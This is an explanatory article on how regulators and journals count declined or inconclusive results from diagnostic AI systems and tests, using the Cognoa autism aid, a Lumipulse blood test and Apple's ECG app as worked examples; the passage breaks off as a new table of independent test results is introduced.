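# How regulators evaluate AI systems that decline to answer some cases

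## What declining to answer means, and how it is measured

Some AI systems that diagnose, identify or classify return "inconclusive", "insufficient quality" or a similar label for some cases instead of an answer, and whoever certifies the system has to decide how to count those cases. One such system is the Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid, which Cognoa now sells as Canvas Dx. It helps doctors diagnose autism spectrum disorder (ASD) in children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a parent or doctor. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads home videos, trained analysts score the videos, and a doctor fills in a second questionnaire. A machine-learning algorithm converts these inputs to a number between 1 and 6. The output is "Positive for ASD" if the number is above an upper threshold, "Negative for ASD" if it is below a lower threshold, and "No Result" if the information does not support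 a reliable result.

"No Result" was the most common output in the trial behind the device's authorisation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2021. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study* reprints the FDA's decision summary, with these counts:

| Device output | Children with ASD | Children without ASD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
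| No Result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The 290 children in the third row are declined cases. A declined case is one for which the system gives no substantive answer, whatever the result is called. Cognoa later changed "No Result" to "Indeterminate", and *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) lists "selective classification", "classification with a reject option" and "classification with abstention" among researchers' terms for this. Some newer systems can also ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), on language models in medicine, separates asking, where the model seeks further facts about the patient, from deferring, where a clinician takes over the case. Both count as declining, unless the new facts lead to an answer.

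### Why a system declines

The simplest reason for a system to decline a case is that the input is unreadable. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) divides inconclusive medical results into invalid ones, where the test did not work properly, and valid ones, where it worked but the result is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. A urine culture contaminated with skin bacteria is invalid, and the laboratory can usually repeat it. But unreadable results are not always random. The paper cites a heart ultrasound study in which calcification of the valve was related to whether doctors could interpret the image, so a system that declines unreadable images would decline some kinds of patients more often than others.

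A case may also lie outside the intended use, meaning the people and conditions for which the maker offers the system. The Cognoa trial excluded children with epilepsy, deafness, fragile X syndrome and several other conditions, and the FDA's summary warns that the device may give unreliable results for them. The label sets this limit, and the software may still return a result if a doctor ignores it. Other systems check for unfamiliar inputs themselves and decline a case that looks too different from their training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this novelty rejection in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. If a clinic screens out an unsuitable patient beforehand, nobody has put the case to the system, so it is not a declined case.

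Evidence can also be readable but fall between the categories. The clearest example is Fujirebio's Lumipulse, a blood test rather than an AI system, which measures the ratio of two proteins to find out whether a patient with memory problems is likely to have the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's disease. A ratio of 0.00738 or more is positive, 0.00370 or less is negative, and anything between is indeterminate. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a study in which about a fifth of 499 patients had indeterminate results, and roughly half of those had amyloid plaques. About half of all the patients in the study had plaques too, so an indeterminate result barely changed the estimated chance that a patient had them. Repeating a test of this kind should give the same result, apart from random measurement error, so the patient needs a different test.

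Finally, a system may decline because its confidence is too low. Many classifiers score each possible result, and the developer can set the system to decline when the best score is below a threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues call this ambiguity rejection. It overlaps with the in-between zone of the blood test. In principle, the blood test's cut-offs apply to something measured in the patient, while in ambiguity rejection they apply to the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. The Cognoa device could fit either category, because its two thresholds apply to a score that the algorithm calculates from many answers.

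One label can cover several of these reasons, which is awkward for a certifier because they need different follow-up, such as retaking a blurred photograph or referring an ambiguous case to a specialist.

### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Accuracy on answered cases is the share of those answers that are right. If a system receives 100 cases, answers 90 and gets 81 of those right, its coverage is 90% and its accuracy on answered cases is also 90% (81 of 90). It has answered 81% of all cases correctly. This share always equals coverage multiplied by accuracy on answered cases. Shinkins and colleagues call coverage "test yield" and the share of all cases answered correctly "effectiveness".

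The invented figures below show what happens when the developer changes the confidence threshold. The middle row is the system just described. With no threshold, the system also answers the ten cases it had declined and gets half of them right. With a strict threshold, it declines 20 more cases, those where it was least sure of its answer. It had answered 8 of those 20 wrong.

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Correct over all cases |
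|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 86 | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Moderate | 90 | 81 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Strict | 70 | 69 | 70% | 98.6% | 69% |

The underlying classifier is the same in every row. Accuracy on answered cases rises from 86% to almost 99% only because the system stops answering the hard cases, and 17 people who would have had a right answer no longer get one. Accuracy improves this way only if the system tends to be less confident on the cases it would get wrong, so that the cases it newly declines contain a larger share of errors than the rest. Here, 8 of the 20 newly declined cases were errors, compared with 9 of the 90 cases answered before. If the system had declined 20 of those 90 at random, its accuracy would have stayed at about 90%.

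*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes the usual response to this trade-off, which is to fix one of the two figures and optimise the other. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) sets out both versions, in which a developer either sets a target coverage and minimises errors or sets a tolerable error rate and maximises coverage.

Cognoa took the second course. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company and the FDA agreed on minimum values for two measures. Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right, had to exceed 65%. Negative predictive value, the same share for negative results, had to exceed 85%. The developers then compared settings that met both minimums but declined different shares of cases. The trial's main objectives also included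 measuring how often the device gave no result, but the FDA's summary lists no limit on that rate. Under such terms, a developer whose device misses the minimums can have it decline more cases until it passes. Cognoa's device scored 81% and 98%, which suggests that it could have answered more children and still met the minimums. The FDA (2025) has since cleared a plan under which Cognoa may adjust the thresholds to raise coverage, which the clearance calls the "determinate rate", as long as the predictive values are maintained.

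An older way to get the same flattering result is to leave difficult cases out of the study. The FDA's nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that doing so makes a device look better than it will be in actual use. The warning is about which patients a study includes, but the arithmetic is the same when the device excludes difficult cases by declining to answer.

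### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Judging whether an answer is right requires a reference standard, which is the best available method of establishing the true answer. In the Cognoa trial, a specialist examined each child and a second specialist reviewed a video of the examination. If they disagreed, a third decided. Coverage needs no reference standard because it measures only how often the device gives an answer. Cognoa could have calculated it for all 585 children who had completed everything the device required, but the published figure is based on the 425 who also saw a specialist.

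A single accuracy figure can hide which errors a system makes, so medical studies normally report both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. In the Cognoa data, for example, the device gave a correct answer for 119 of 425 children, or 28%. A program that called every child negative would have been right for 303 of them, or 71%, but would have missed every child with autism.

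The Cognoa device's reported sensitivity is 98.4%, or 63 of the 64 children with autism for whom it gave a result. The trial included another 58 children with autism for whom it gave no result, and counting them as misses lowers sensitivity to 51.6%. The FDA mixed the two groups when it announced the authorisation. It reported accurate determinations for 98.4% of patients with the condition, which is a percentage of the 64, but one false negative out of all 122. The reported specificity of 78.9% leaves out a larger share of children, since it is based on 56 correct results among 71 of the 303 children without autism.

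The table also shows that the device gave an answer for 52% of the children with autism and 23% of those without. Coverage also depends on the setting. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) followed 80 children whose family doctors had special training in autism. The device gave an answer for 52.5% of them, compared with 32% in the original trial. Every answer agreed with the doctor's final diagnosis, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the doctors had the device's output when they made the diagnosis. That problem does not affect the difference in coverage, although 80 children is a small group.

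### When declining is the safer behaviour

Megerian and colleagues call the indeterminate output a risk control, and their data give this some support. Specialists found at least one developmental or behavioural disorder in 91% of the children for whom the device gave no result. Their cases were complicated, and a confident wrong answer could have misled a family for years. The device's labelling suggests further testing when there is no result. Yet the FDA's announcement lists "no result" among the device's risks, next to false positives and false negatives, because it can delay a diagnosis. Both views seem partly right, and which matters more depends on how much harm an error would do compared with a delay.

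It also depends on what people do after the system declines. Many studies simulate this step by assuming that doctors will then perform exactly as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 US clinicians, who read real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure and chose treatments. They did three cases unaided, then six with an AI that gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any combination of which can cause the condition. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the researchers, who knew the diagnoses, withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

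| Where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld | Treatment accuracy | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the unaided level, but missed treatments stayed about as frequent as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues think that some clinicians may have read "the model defers" as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose from the unaided level by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that comparison. This was an online exercise, and the unaided cases always came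 first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise. Still, clinicians undertreated the hypothetical patients even though the AI declined almost exactly the cases it should have, which no real system manages.

Real systems often decline the wrong cases. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave language models psychiatric cases that experts had sorted by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis, and told the models they could abstain. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that lacked enough information. Mistral-3.1-24B did better on these cases, but it also declined nearly 60% of the cases it could have answered. Coverage alone would not reveal either fault, because it shows how many cases a system declined but not which ones.

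A change in how often a system declines can be a sign of trouble. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Lumipulse G pTau217/BAmyloid 142 Plasma Ratio* (2026) concerns four lots of cartridges for the Alzheimer's blood test that could give falsely raised ratios, which put too many patients in the indeterminate and positive zones. Fujirebio told laboratories to stop using them in December 2025. In the notice, an unnecessary "indeterminate" counts as an inaccurate result because it leads to more tests for the patient.

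### Who certifies

In the United States, the FDA decides whether most medical AI systems may go on sale. Under its 510(k) route, a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA cleared the Alzheimer's blood test this way, by comparison with an earlier Fujirebio test on spinal fluid, and reported the share of indeterminate results alongside the accuracy figures in its press release. The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices of a new type. The FDA creates a new category for the device and sets binding requirements for it, called special controls. Later devices can then use the 510(k) route by comparison with the first. In the European Union, a manufacturer of all but the lowest-risk medical devices needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation authorised by a member state to issue them. Outside medicine,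 government agencies, independent test laboratories and standards bodies share this work.

The Cognoa device went through De Novo review, so its special controls now apply to every later autism aid of the same type. They require the maker to evaluate sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values against a reference method, and to explain each possible output in the labelling. They do not require the maker to evaluate coverage, and they do not specify whether sensitivity and specificity should include the children who got no result.

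## How a declined case is counted in a study

Suppose that researchers try a new test on 200 people, half of whom have a disease, and get these results:

| Test result | People with the disease | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 4 |
| Negative | 8 | 86 |
| No result | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity and specificity allow for only two results, positive and negative, so the researchers must decide what to do with the 22 people who got no result. They can leave these people out, or count them all as errors, all as positive or all as negative. Counting them as errors means treating the 12 people with the disease as missed cases and the 10 without it as false alarms.

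| Treatment of the 22 declined cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90.9% (80 of 88) | 95.6% (86 of 90) |
| Counted as errors | 80% (80 of 100) | 86% (86 of 100) |
| Counted as positive | 92% (92 of 100) | 86% (86 of 100) |
| Counted as negative | 80% (80 of 100) | 96% (96 of 100) |

Researchers can also avoid the choice by publishing "no result" as its own row. Statisticians call the resulting table a 3-by-2 table because it has three possible results and two groups of people.

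All four calculations are correct, but they can lead to opposite decisions. Regulators often set a performance goal, a figure fixed before the study that the system must reach. If the goals here were 85% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity, the system would pass only if the researchers left the declined cases out. It would miss the specificity goal if they counted those cases as positive, the sensitivity goal if they counted them as negative, and both goals if they counted them as errors.

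### Leaving declined cases out

A study can leave declined cases out of its accuracy figure. A doctor who already has a result wants to know how far to trust it, and the people who got no result seem irrelevant to that. Apple's study of its heart rhythm app calculated accuracy this way, using only readable recordings.

Leaving cases out is also reasonable if the test failed for reasons unrelated to the patient. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of CT urography, a scan that can show bladder cancer. Of the 747 scans, the researchers left out 5 that had failed for technical reasons, after finding that these failures were unrelated to whether the patient had cancer. They reported the number of failures and their causes. Another 111 scans worked properly but gave no clear answer. Leaving those out as well would have produced a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%, which Shinkins and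 colleagues consider artificially inflated.

Leaving declined cases out of the calculation assumes that the test would have done as well on them as on the cases it answered. In the 200-person example, the test gave no answer for 12 of the 100 people with the disease, and its sensitivity for the other 88 was 90.9%. Its sensitivity for all 100 would be about the same if it would have detected about 11 of those 12. If they were harder cases and it would have detected only 6, its sensitivity would be 86%. Leaving cases out is therefore harmless only if declining is unrelated to how hard the case is.

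According to *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014), excluding declined cases does not distort sensitivity or specificity if, among people with the disease, whether the test gives a result is independent of what that result would have been, and the same is true among people without the disease. A test can meet this condition even if it declines more often in one group than in the other, but the difference distorts the apparent share of people who have the disease, and therefore the predictive values.

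A contaminated urine sample probably meets this condition, but an AI system that declines when its confidence is low does not, because its developers designed it to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong.

Repeating the test sometimes avoids the problem. *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output*, a paper by Biswas of the FDA's device centre, summarises advice that Begg and colleagues gave in 1986. If failures are related to the disease, researchers should repeat the test until it gives a definite result and use that result. If they cannot repeat it, they should report the failures separately. Repeating the test works when a photograph is blurred, but it does not help much when the photograph is good and the software still declines to answer.

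### Counting declined cases as errors

An intention-to-diagnose analysis keeps every tested person in the denominator, including those who got no result. The name comes from drug trials, where an intention-to-treat analysis still counts patients who stopped taking the drug. The version that Georg Schütz, Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey proposed in 2012 counts every declined case as an error.

Researchers tested the effect of counting unreadable scans as errors in studies of CT angiography, a scan that shows whether the arteries of the heart have narrowed. The reference standard was conventional angiography, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the arteries. *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013), a doctoral thesis based on this work, reports that the researchers found 120 suitable studies, which dealt with unreadable scans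 in very different ways. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to compare results with and without this method. When unreadable scans counted as errors, the combined sensitivity fell from 98.2% to 92.7%. The positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a positive result is among people with the disease than among people without it, fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

The argument for this method is that all of these patients came for a diagnosis and some left without one. The method also prevents a developer from improving a device's score by having it decline more cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, recommends the method, and *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* applied it to data from many studies of the same heart scan.

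Ma and colleagues disagreed. They recalculated the 26 studies under each method, with a different statistical model:

| Treatment of unreadable heart scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |

A simulation compared ways of counting patients who got no result, using thousands of sets of studies of an imaginary test with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%. When 10% of patients in each group got no result, counting them as errors understated both figures by roughly an eighth of their true values, while leaving them out gave almost exactly the right figures.

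However, the simulation assumed that the test failed at random within each group, and if so, leaving out the failed tests has to work. That assumption is doubtful for heart scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that unreadable areas are especially common where the arteries contain calcium deposits, and a forced reading of those areas would probably be wrong more often than usual. The two sides also seem to measure different things. Ma and colleagues estimate how well the scan would do if every image were readable, while Schütz and his co-authors estimate how many patients get a right answer from the scan as it is. A certifier is usually more interested in the second figure, because patients will use the real product.

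Another weakness of counting declined cases as errors is that the result depends heavily on the equipment. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* also used this method, and nearly half of its patients had been examined on scanners with fewer than 64 rows of detectors. These older scanners produced most of the unreadable scans and lowered the combined figures, so a modern scanner may well do better.

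The method also assumes that every ill patient without a result is treated as healthy and every healthy one as ill. This could not happen in a clinic, because doctors don't know which of these patients are ill. The figures of 80% and 86% in the 200-person example are better understood as lower limits. If declining counts the same as a wrong answer, a developer also has no reason to let a system decline, since even a random guess will sometimes be right.

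### Counting them all as positive or all as negative

Shinkins and colleagues think that no single method is best and that the analysis should follow what doctors will do with the patient. In the bladder cancer study, the researchers tested whether the scan could replace an examination with a flexible camera. Because missing a cancer is so serious, patients with an unclear scan would go on to a more invasive examination, just like patients with a positive scan. Counting the 111 unclear scans as positive gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83%. The positive predictive value falls from 99% to 58%, so about four in ten patients sent for the invasive examination would not have cancer.

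*Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* shows a similar drop in accuracy among candidates for heart valve replacement. Of 285 arteries examined, 78 were unreadable. Including them lowered overall accuracy from 87% to 66% and positive predictive value from 56% to 27%. Negative predictive value stayed at 95%, which suggests that the researchers counted the unreadable arteries as positive. This is sensible for a scan that doctors use to rule out disease, because they cannot rule it out in an artery they cannot see.

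Counting declined cases as negative makes sense if people without a result receive no further care. That could happen in a screening programme that contacts only people who test positive.

Biswas sets out a way to calculate which choice fits, based on work by Simel and colleagues in the 1980s. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a person who has the disease and *R* the harm of treating a person who does not. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio for "no result", which in the 200-person example is 12% divided by 10%, or 1.2. Treating the people who got no result does more good than harm if the share of patients with the disease is greater than

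1 / (1 + (*B*/*R*) × *L*).

If the benefit is four times the harm, this comes to about 17%. In a hospital clinic where half the patients have the disease, doctors should treat people who got no result, and a study for that clinic should count them as positive. In a screening programme where 5% have it, doctors should leave them untreated, and the study should count them as negative. The right way to count can therefore change with the setting even if the test and its error rates stay the same. The formula leaves out the option of another test, which most doctors would choose if they had one.

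Counting declined cases as either positive or negative also inflates one of the two figures. In the example, counting them as positive gives a sensitivity of 92%, compared with 90.9% when they are left out, although the test gave no result for those 12 people. A test that declined every case would have a sensitivity of 100% if declined cases counted as positive, and a specificity of 100% if they counted as negative. The other figure would be zero, so a certifier has to look at both.

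### Giving declined cases their own row

Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, complained that researchers either excluded patients with such results or put them in the wrong cells of the standard four-cell table. They proposed expanding the table to six cells. Biswas recommends the same table with a few extra columns, which for the 200-person example would look like this:

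| Test result | With the disease | Without it | Share of all people | Chance of having the disease | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 4 | 42% | 95% | 20 |
| No result | 12 | 10 | 11% | 55% | 1.2 |
| Negative | 8 | 86 | 47% | 9% | 0.09 |

The middle row contains information that the other methods lose. A likelihood ratio close to 1 means getting no result barely changes the probability that a person is ill. A ratio of 5 would make "no result" a warning sign that doctors should follow up quickly. Readers can also calculate every other version of sensitivity and specificity from this table.

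Counting declined cases in an extra row gives a regulator no single figure to compare with a performance goal. Biswas accepts that the row is of limited use if doctors cannot apply it to decisions about patients. A common compromise, used in the study of the eye-screening system IDx-DR, is to leave declined cases out of sensitivity and specificity and report coverage separately. Shinkins and colleagues worry that readers will skip the unfamiliar coverage figure and remember only the other two. Researchers who combine the results of many studies usually use only sensitivity and specificity, so coverage is missing from the summaries that doctors rely on.

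Researchers also disagree somewhat about what belongs in the extra row. Simel and colleagues include every kind of missing answer. Shinkins and colleagues would include only valid but unclear results and list failed tests separately with their causes, which gives a certifier more information. With AI systems, it may be hard to check whether a test failed or gave an unclear result, because the same software can judge the quality of an image and make the diagnosis.

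Researchers must also decide what counts as one case. *Segment-Level Evaluability of Dedicated Non-ECG-Gated Coronary CT Angiography* examined heart scans of 320 patients, taken without synchronising the scanner to the heartbeat. At least one artery segment was unreadable in 202 patients (63%), although the typical patient had only one such segment. A study could exclude all 202 patients, or exclude only the unreadable segments and keep every patient.

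### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance recommends parts of several of these methods. Makers should account for everyone in a study, including how many people they planned to test, tested, included in the final analysis and left out. They should also report the number of "ambiguous" results, broken down by what the reference standard showed. Together with the usual positive and negative results, this gives the full 3-by-2 table. The FDA also asks for each accuracy figure as both a fraction and a percentage, so a reader would see 80/88 next to 90.9% and could notice that 12 people were missing.

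The FDA considers it inappropriate to discard "equivocal" results when calculating a test's accuracy, because this is likely to bias the figures. As an alternative, it suggests reporting two sets of figures, one counting the equivocal results as positive and the other counting them as negative. For the 200-person example, the first set would be 92% and 86%, and the second would be 80% and 96%. The FDA adds that this may not be reasonable in every situation and advises makers to consult its statisticians.

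Reporting two sets of figures works well when a test declines few cases, but the sets can be too far apart to be much help when it declines many. In the Cognoa trial, where 290 of 425 children got no result, specificity would be 18% in one set and 95% in the other.

The guidance uses "ambiguous" for anything other than a positive or negative result, including incomplete or unavailable results. It uses "equivocal" only for results that the test itself, used as instructed, classifies as something other than positive or negative. If a laboratory loses a sample, the maker should report it, but the warning against discarding results does not seem to apply. The warning probably applies if an AI system labels a photograph "insufficient quality", because that label is one of the system's normal outputs.

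The guidance is nonbinding, so makers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. It also covers only tests with two possible outcomes, and the FDA acknowledges that its measures "do not directly apply" to a test with a third. For a company whose AI system can decline cases, the guidance therefore contains a clear warning against ignoring those cases and one suggestion for counting them, but it sets no limit on how many there may be.

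### What journals ask for, and how often authors comply

Medical journals use a checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), published in 2003 and revised in 2015. Under item 15 of the revised list, researchers should report how they handled indeterminate results from the test or the reference standard.

EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* is the official explanation of item 15. It says that some tests produce indeterminate results in up to 40% of cases, and it encourages authors always to report how many there were and why. It calls counting them all as errors the "worst-case scenario" (92% in the 200-person example) and counting them all as correct the "best-case scenario" (96%). Its model example is a study of appendicitis in children that used the worst case. But item 15 does not require any particular method, so a study that leaves out every declined case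 still complies if it reports doing so.

In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version of the checklist for studies of AI systems, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, which another research team filled in for its own study, lists 40 items, 14 of them new and specific to AI.

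Most studies have not reported indeterminate results as requested. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews that had checked 1,156 studies against the original STARD list, and only 35% of the studies had reported these results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers interpreted the item differently.

More recent figures come from two radiology journals. *Radiology* made the checklist compulsory in 2016, and *European Radiology* began to encourage its use in 2017. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues examined *Radiology* in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (2023) and *European Radiology* in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (2022).

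| Studies that reported how they handled indeterminate results | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| *Radiology* | 11 of 39 (28%) | 6 of 27 (22%) |
| *European Radiology* | 7 of 42 (17%) | 4 of 72 (6%) |

Overall compliance with the checklist improved in both journals, but compliance with this item did not. The numbers are too small to show that reporting of indeterminate results got worse, and some authors may have had no such results and not thought to mention it. Even so, a compulsory checklist did not solve the problem in *Radiology*. Only 3 of the 27 *Radiology* studies from 2019 included a table of the test's results against the reference standard, which is another STARD item. Without that table, a reader usually cannot recalculate the figures under a different method.

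## Heart rhythm apps: accuracy on readable recordings only

Apple's ECG app, which the FDA authorised in September 2018, met its performance goals in a study whose calculations excluded cases the app declined to classify. The app runs on the Apple Watch and looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular beating of the heart's upper chambers that is a leading cause of stroke and often goes unnoticed. Apple used the De Novo route, so the FDA's decision also created the category that later heart rhythm apps have joined.

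### When the app declines

To take a reading, the wearer holds a finger against the watch's crown for 30 seconds. The watch records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and the software classifies it. Innolitics reprints the FDA's decision summary, which lists these results:

| Result | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm) | A regular beat of 50 to 100 per minute, with fewer than four extra beats |
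| Atrial fibrillation | Atrial fibrillation at 50 to 120 beats per minute |
| Inconclusive | A regular beat above 100, any heart rate above 120 or below 50, or another kind of irregular rhythm |
| Inconclusive (poor reading) | Noise or a weak signal |

In Apple's study, the two inconclusive results are "unclassified" and "unreadable". Atrial fibrillation at 130 beats per minute gives an unclassified result even when the recording is clear, because the heart rate is above the software's limit.

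People with other heart rhythm problems are also much more likely to get no answer. Apple (2020) reports that a later version of the app could not classify 49% of test recordings with frequent extra beats from the lower chambers. When every second beat was an extra one, the figure was 93%.

### What the study counted

Apple enrolled 602 people at five sites. About half were in atrial fibrillation at the time, and the others had no known history of it. Staff showed participants how to sit and hold the watch, then recorded their heart rhythm with the app and a standard 12-lead hospital ECG at the same time. Three cardiologists read the hospital ECG without knowing the app's result, and their majority reading was the reference standard. Each person made three pairs of recordings, but only the first pair counted.

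The performance goals were 90% for sensitivity and 92% for specificity. The app passed only if the lower end of the margin of error for each result was above the goal. For this test, the protocol counted only recordings that were both readable and classifiable. The table gives the results for everyone with an app result in the study whom the cardiologists found to be in atrial fibrillation or normal rhythm.

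| App's result | People in atrial fibrillation | People in normal rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 236 | 1 |
| Normal rhythm | 4 | 238 |
| Unclassified | 7 | 6 |
| Unreadable | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 277 | 263 |

The app declined 61 of these 540 people, and whether it meets the goals depends on how they count.

| Treatment of the 61 declined cases | Sensitivity (goal 90%) | Specificity (goal 92%) |
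|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.3% (236 of 240) | 99.6% (238 of 239) |
| Unclassified counted as errors, unreadable left out | 95.5% (236 of 247) | 97.1% (238 of 245) |
| All counted as errors | 85.2% (236 of 277) | 90.5% (238 of 263) |
| All counted as positive | 98.6% (273 of 277) | 90.5% (238 of 263) |
| All counted as negative | 85.2% (236 of 277) | 99.6% (262 of 263) |

The app passes in the first two rows and misses at least one goal in the other three. When every declined case counts as an error, the margin of error for sensitivity runs from 80.5% to 89.2%, entirely below the goal, and the one for specificity runs from 86.3% to 93.8%.

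Apple itself published the calculation in the second row. The calculation separates recordings that the software could read but not classify from those it could not read at all, much as Shinkins and colleagues recommend. The app still passes, so the outcome depends on the unreadable recordings. Leaving them out would be harmless if recordings were unreadable at random, but that is doubtful here.

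The app declined to give a result for 37 of the 277 people in atrial fibrillation (13%) and 24 of the 263 in normal rhythm (9%). By itself, this difference could be due to chance, but a cardiologist who read the watch's recordings by eye also found more of them unreadable among people in atrial fibrillation (9%) than among those in normal rhythm (4%). Age may partly explain this, since the people in atrial fibrillation averaged 74 years old and those in normal rhythm averaged 60.

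Every row leaves out 46 participants for whom the study had no app result. Fourteen of them should not have been enrolled, and most of the others had no result for technical reasons, such as a watch recording that did not line up in time with the hospital ECG. Many of these problems came from the study rather than the app, so it seems fair to exclude these participants. Counting all 46 as errors would lower both figures to about 81%.

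The cardiologists had to put people whose atrial fibrillation was faster than 120 beats per minute in a category called "others", which counts towards neither sensitivity nor specificity. Even the 85.2% therefore describes only people whose heart rate was within the app's range, or close to it.

The FDA's summary includes the less favourable figures, 85.2% and 90.5%, and its assessment of benefits and risks mentions that about 1 reading in 8 was inconclusive. This partly follows the agency's 2007 guidance, which advises against discarding equivocal results, but the performance goals applied only to the favourable figures.

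Apple also tested the software on ECGs from two existing databases, cut into 30-second strips. In that test, a strip without atrial fibrillation counted as a true negative if the software called it either normal or inconclusive. The main calculation in the other test left out inconclusive results. The FDA blacked out most of the numbers from the database test, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results.

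### How the exclusion became part of the category

The FDA authorised Apple's app to detect atrial fibrillation or normal rhythm "on a classifiable waveform". A recording that the app cannot classify is therefore outside its stated use, and declining it does not contradict any of Apple's claims.

People can check most limits on a device's use beforehand, such as this app's minimum user age of 22. But nobody knows whether a waveform is classifiable until the software has tried to classify it, so the software determines which cases the accuracy claim covers.

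The FDA (2022) added the category to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 870.2345. The special controls, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2345*, require makers to test the app in people under the expected conditions of use. Makers must show that the app can obtain an ECG of sufficient quality and report sensitivity and either specificity or positive predictive value. The labelling must explain the outputs and describe when the app may perform less well. The controls don't require makers to count declined recordings or report coverage, though they don't require makers to exclude those recordings.

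The requirement for an ECG of sufficient quality could have served as a minimum for coverage, but Apple met it by comparing the shapes of heartbeats. Technicians took recordings from 139 randomly chosen participants and compared six consecutive beats with the same beats on the hospital ECG. The shapes matched for 125 of 126 people, or 99%. The other 13 were left out. Apple explains that technicians excluded a recording if they could not find six clean beats in a row, so even this test of recording quality left out poor recordings. Counting those 13 as failures would have lowered the result to 90%, which still meets the goal of 80%.

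The FDA cleared Apple's second version, ECG 2.0, in October 2020 through the 510(k) route, based on a comparison with the first version. ECG 2.0 can detect atrial fibrillation at up to 150 beats per minute. Apple's public summary, reprinted by Innolitics, repeats the phrase "on a classifiable waveform" and reports 98.5% sensitivity and 99.3% specificity "in classifiable recordings". Unlike the 2018 summary, which the FDA wrote, it does not give the share of inconclusive results or any accuracy figures that include them.

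Apple published the missing numbers in its 2020 paper. They combine recordings made at rest and after exercise, so many people appear twice.

| ECG 2.0 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Declined recordings left out | 98.5% (474 of 481) | 99.3% (436 of 439) |
| Declined recordings counted as errors | 91.7% (474 of 517) | 94.2% (436 of 463) |

Both figures in the second row are above the goals of 90% and 92%, although the lower end of the margin of error for sensitivity would probably be just below its goal. The improvement on the first version is considerable, but it cannot be seen from the public summary.

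Innolitics' *QDA · Electrocardiograph Software For Over-The-Counter Use* lists nine authorisations in this category. Besides Apple's two, they include apps from Samsung, Fitbit and Garmin. The newest are from WHOOP (April 2025) and Withings (June 2025). All nine come under the same special controls, which did not require any of these companies to count inconclusive recordings or keep them below a limit.

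### What independent tests found

Researchers in Basel tested five devices on 201 patients who came to a hospital cardiology service, 62 of whom were in atrial fibrillation. They compared each device with a 12-lead ECG that doctors had read. *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) gives these results:
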